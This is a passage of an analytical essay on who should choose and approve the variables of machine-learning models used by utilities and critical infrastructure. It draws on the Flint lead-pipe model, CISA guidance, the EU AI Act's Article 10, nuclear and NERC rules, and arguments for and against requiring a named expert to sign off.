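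According to Route Fifty's article, the 2017 method might have removed nearly all the remaining lead during 2018. This is plausible, since a 50% hit rate on that year's 10,531 digs would have been enough. But some owners would still have refused access, and the last lines would have been harder to find.

### The vendor's model and the operator's knowledge

In Flint, the researchers had the model while the city controlled the digging. At many utilities, a vendor has the model but the utility's staff are the ones who know the plant. The vendor may never hear that a technician has replaced a sensor the model depends on, and the staff may be unable to inspect the model for faults. Researchers suspected that one input weakened Epic's first sepsis model, but they could not retrain the model to check because it was proprietary.

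CISA describes three ways for an owner to get an AI system. An owner who builds the system in-house has complete control over the design but needs data scientists. If the owner customises a vendor's system, the plant's experts can propose variables. If the owner buys a finished system, people who have never seen the plant have probably already chosen the variables.

CISA advises owners to negotiate for details of a product's AI functions, a list of its software components and information on where its models run. It also says vendors should warn customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and should let operators switch off AI functions under agreed conditions. These recommendations do not cover the model's target, its input variables or the operating conditions in its training records.

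An owner could also ask the vendor how it defined a failure, which inputs the model uses and in what units, and which sites and years the records come from. One page per model would be enough. A vendor may call this a trade secret, but it can name the inputs without revealing how the model combines them. The operator would have to promise something in return, such as telling the vendor before replacing a sensor that supplies one of those inputs.

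Security concerns make it harder for plant owners and AI vendors to exchange information. CISA warns that operating data can reveal sensitive information and that an owner may not want vendors to train on it. A vendor without the plant's records has to train on data from other plants, where a pump may run at different speeds or pressures. The owner can then test the model on its own records, without sharing them, before relying on it. These records should preferably include days that its operators remember as difficult.

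### What the joint guidance asks of owners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies calls for specialised domain knowledge to curate high-quality, comprehensive datasets, and states that "OT [operational technology] operator expertise is necessary for capturing this specialized knowledge". It says this is hard because some equipment is old or custom-built and safety-related edge cases are difficult to record.

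The agencies also want owners to set clear policies and lines of accountability. They say this should involve senior leaders, cybersecurity staff, experts in operational technology, IT and AI, and any vendors needed for oversight. The NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, summarises the main advice as using AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, keeping a person involved in critical decisions, and having a fail-safe.

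The passage on curating data does not specify who should collect the operators' knowledge, whether this happens before or after the developer chooses a target, or who resolves disagreements between operators and developers. Because it omits these details, an owner could follow it by inviting an operator to one meeting.

CISA's fictional generator project also doesn't assign anyone to define a failure, though it names the operations team, maintenance personnel and equipment owners as stakeholders and sets goals of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A maintenance engineer would probably add the risk of missed failures.

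The guidance is advice, so an owner who ignores it breaks no rule.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules on training data for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a dangerous burst would probably qualify, but a day-ahead demand forecast or a maintenance planner might not if its failure would not directly endanger people or property. Article 10 may therefore not apply to much of the advisory AI that utilities use.

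The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A utility that builds a model for itself can also be a provider. The provider must manage its design choices, the origin, labelling and cleaning of the data, and its assumptions about what the data measure, and it must identify gaps in the data. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose, and they must reflect the setting where people will use it.

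These duties apply to several of the faults that domain experts can find. A provider that counts every work order as a failure is making an assumption about what the data measure. Records that include no freezing holidays have a gap. But Article 10 does not state who must choose or approve the variables, or require that person to know the physical system. The Act's rules on quality management require the provider to set out its staff's responsibilities, and the provider could make a data scientist responsible for the variables. For critical infrastructure, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside body.

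A utility that uses a high-risk system, called the deployer, must assign competent people to oversee it. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this duty survived the 2026 amendments. Those people may know the plant well, but someone else has already chosen the system's target and inputs. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

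None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the European standards committee time to publish detailed standards, and regulators will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the corresponding duties. These standards could still specify who reviews the variables.

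Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new date is fixed even if the standards are late. A high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though an additional rule applies to systems for public authorities. If regulators treat a new input as a significant change, a vendor may put off adding one, such as rooftop solar capacity, to an old model that needs it.

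### Nuclear plants and the US grid

US nuclear rules come closer to requiring that someone else review the choice of variables. Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires someone other than the original designers to check the design of safety-related equipment, though the checkers may work for the same company. The rule predates modern machine learning and does not mention input variables, but if a plant used a trained model for a safety-related function, the checkers would presumably have to examine the model's input variables. A model that schedules maintenance on ordinary pumps would probably fall outside the rule.

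In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper bases the level of care a system needs on how much harm its failure could do and how independently it acts. A model that adjusts a valve would therefore need closer review than one that advises an engineer. The paper offers principles and creates no new legal duties, much like EASA's guidance for aviation.

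TOP-003, one of NERC's mandatory reliability standards for the US grid, requires transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply and demand to keep a written specification of the data they need for planning and monitoring. Other companies must then supply those data. The standard makes grid organisations responsible for deciding what data they need, but it does not cover the choice of inputs for a forecasting model.

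NERC's cold-weather standard, EOP-012, requires power plant owners to calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site, defined as the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly temperatures in December, January and February since the start of 2000. Twenty-five winters contain about 54,000 such hours, so the coldest 108 determine the result. Those hours could come from a few storms, and a colder spell in the 1980s would not count. The standard specifies the variable, the records to use and who does the calculation, but it covers preparing equipment, not training a model.

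None of these rules requires a named domain expert to approve a model's variables. The nuclear design rule requires a suitable kind of check, but only for a narrow set of equipment. The AI Act covers how variables are chosen but lets the provider pick the reviewer.

### Should an expert have to sign off?

Without waiting for a regulator, an owner could require a named domain expert to approve the target, inputs, training records and operating conditions before training starts, and again whenever one of them changes. Technicians would then know whom to tell about a new sensor. In the projects that Sambasivan and colleagues studied, problems caused by missing expertise mostly came to light after developers had built the model, when fixing them meant collecting new data or improving labels. An earlier review could have caught some of these problems, though neither interview study compared projects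 with and without formal approval.

The managers in Flint set aside a model that worked, and approving its variables would not have prevented that. An owner should also name someone who must approve, and explain in writing, any decision to stop using a model or to use it for a different goal. A contractor who had to write down why it was digging in the Second Ward first might have asked for the address scores. Residents would also have had someone to question. One resident, Arthur Woodson, complained to the city council that they had never been able to speak to AECOM (Water Online, 2019).

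Expert time is expensive, and experts have other work. One interviewee of Sambasivan and colleagues pointed out that a doctor entering data is not paying attention to the patient. A control-room operator has the same problem during a shift. But reviewing a list of variables takes much less time than labelling thousands of records. Collecting written expert knowledge for the money-laundering model took about two person-days, and workshops where experts draw causal graphs last two to four hours. In Flint, one unnecessary excavation cost $2,500 to $3,000. For a small model whose errors cost little, such as TrønderEnergi's forecast of grid losses, a short conversation may be enough.

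Experts also disagree. A developer of insurance software told Sambasivan and colleagues that 10–15% of the past decisions used as labels were wrong, and that two people could judge the same claim differently. The organisations that classified the same wind-turbine reports disagreed even more. A developer who leaves experts out still adopts one person's view, without knowing that there is another. The person who signs can record both definitions of a failure, and the developer can train the model with each. The disagreement hardly matters if both versions rank the same pumps as the riskiest, but otherwise the owner has to choose a definition before anyone relies on the model.

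Experts may also build old assumptions into the model. Trenching crews widely believed that speeding up caused load peaks, but the data did not support this. In Flint, people at first trusted the city's pipe records, but excavations showed how unreliable the records were. An expert's approval should therefore carry different weight for different questions. If a mechanic says that a reading is in the wrong unit or will not exist when the model runs, the developer should fix the problem before going further. If the mechanic says that a variable has no effect, the developer can test that claim. Experts should not be able to block a variable just because nobody has used it before.

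The most serious objection is that experts may approve whatever the developer puts in front of them. Doctors who saw scores from the health-care algorithm that predicted cost did little to correct its bias. Relying on AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Communications of the ACM reports that clinicians who had worked with AI found precancerous lesions in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4%. Reviewing a list of variables is a different task from spotting lesions, but an engineer who has stopped forecasting demand by hand may also be slower to notice a missing input.

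A reviewer is more likely to look closely when the task is concrete. The wildlife patrollers could dispute the poaching model because they saw specific places on a map and knew what happened there. An engineer could review the forecasts for ten difficult days alongside the list of inputs, and name at least one condition missing from the records. The reviewer also needs the authority to delay a launch, and should not report to the manager whose deadline depends on that launch.

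The owner can test the review by having the developer add a deliberate mistake to the list, such as a spare-parts order that crews place only after they have diagnosed a fault. If the reviewer signs anyway, the owner knows that the review needs more time or a different reviewer.
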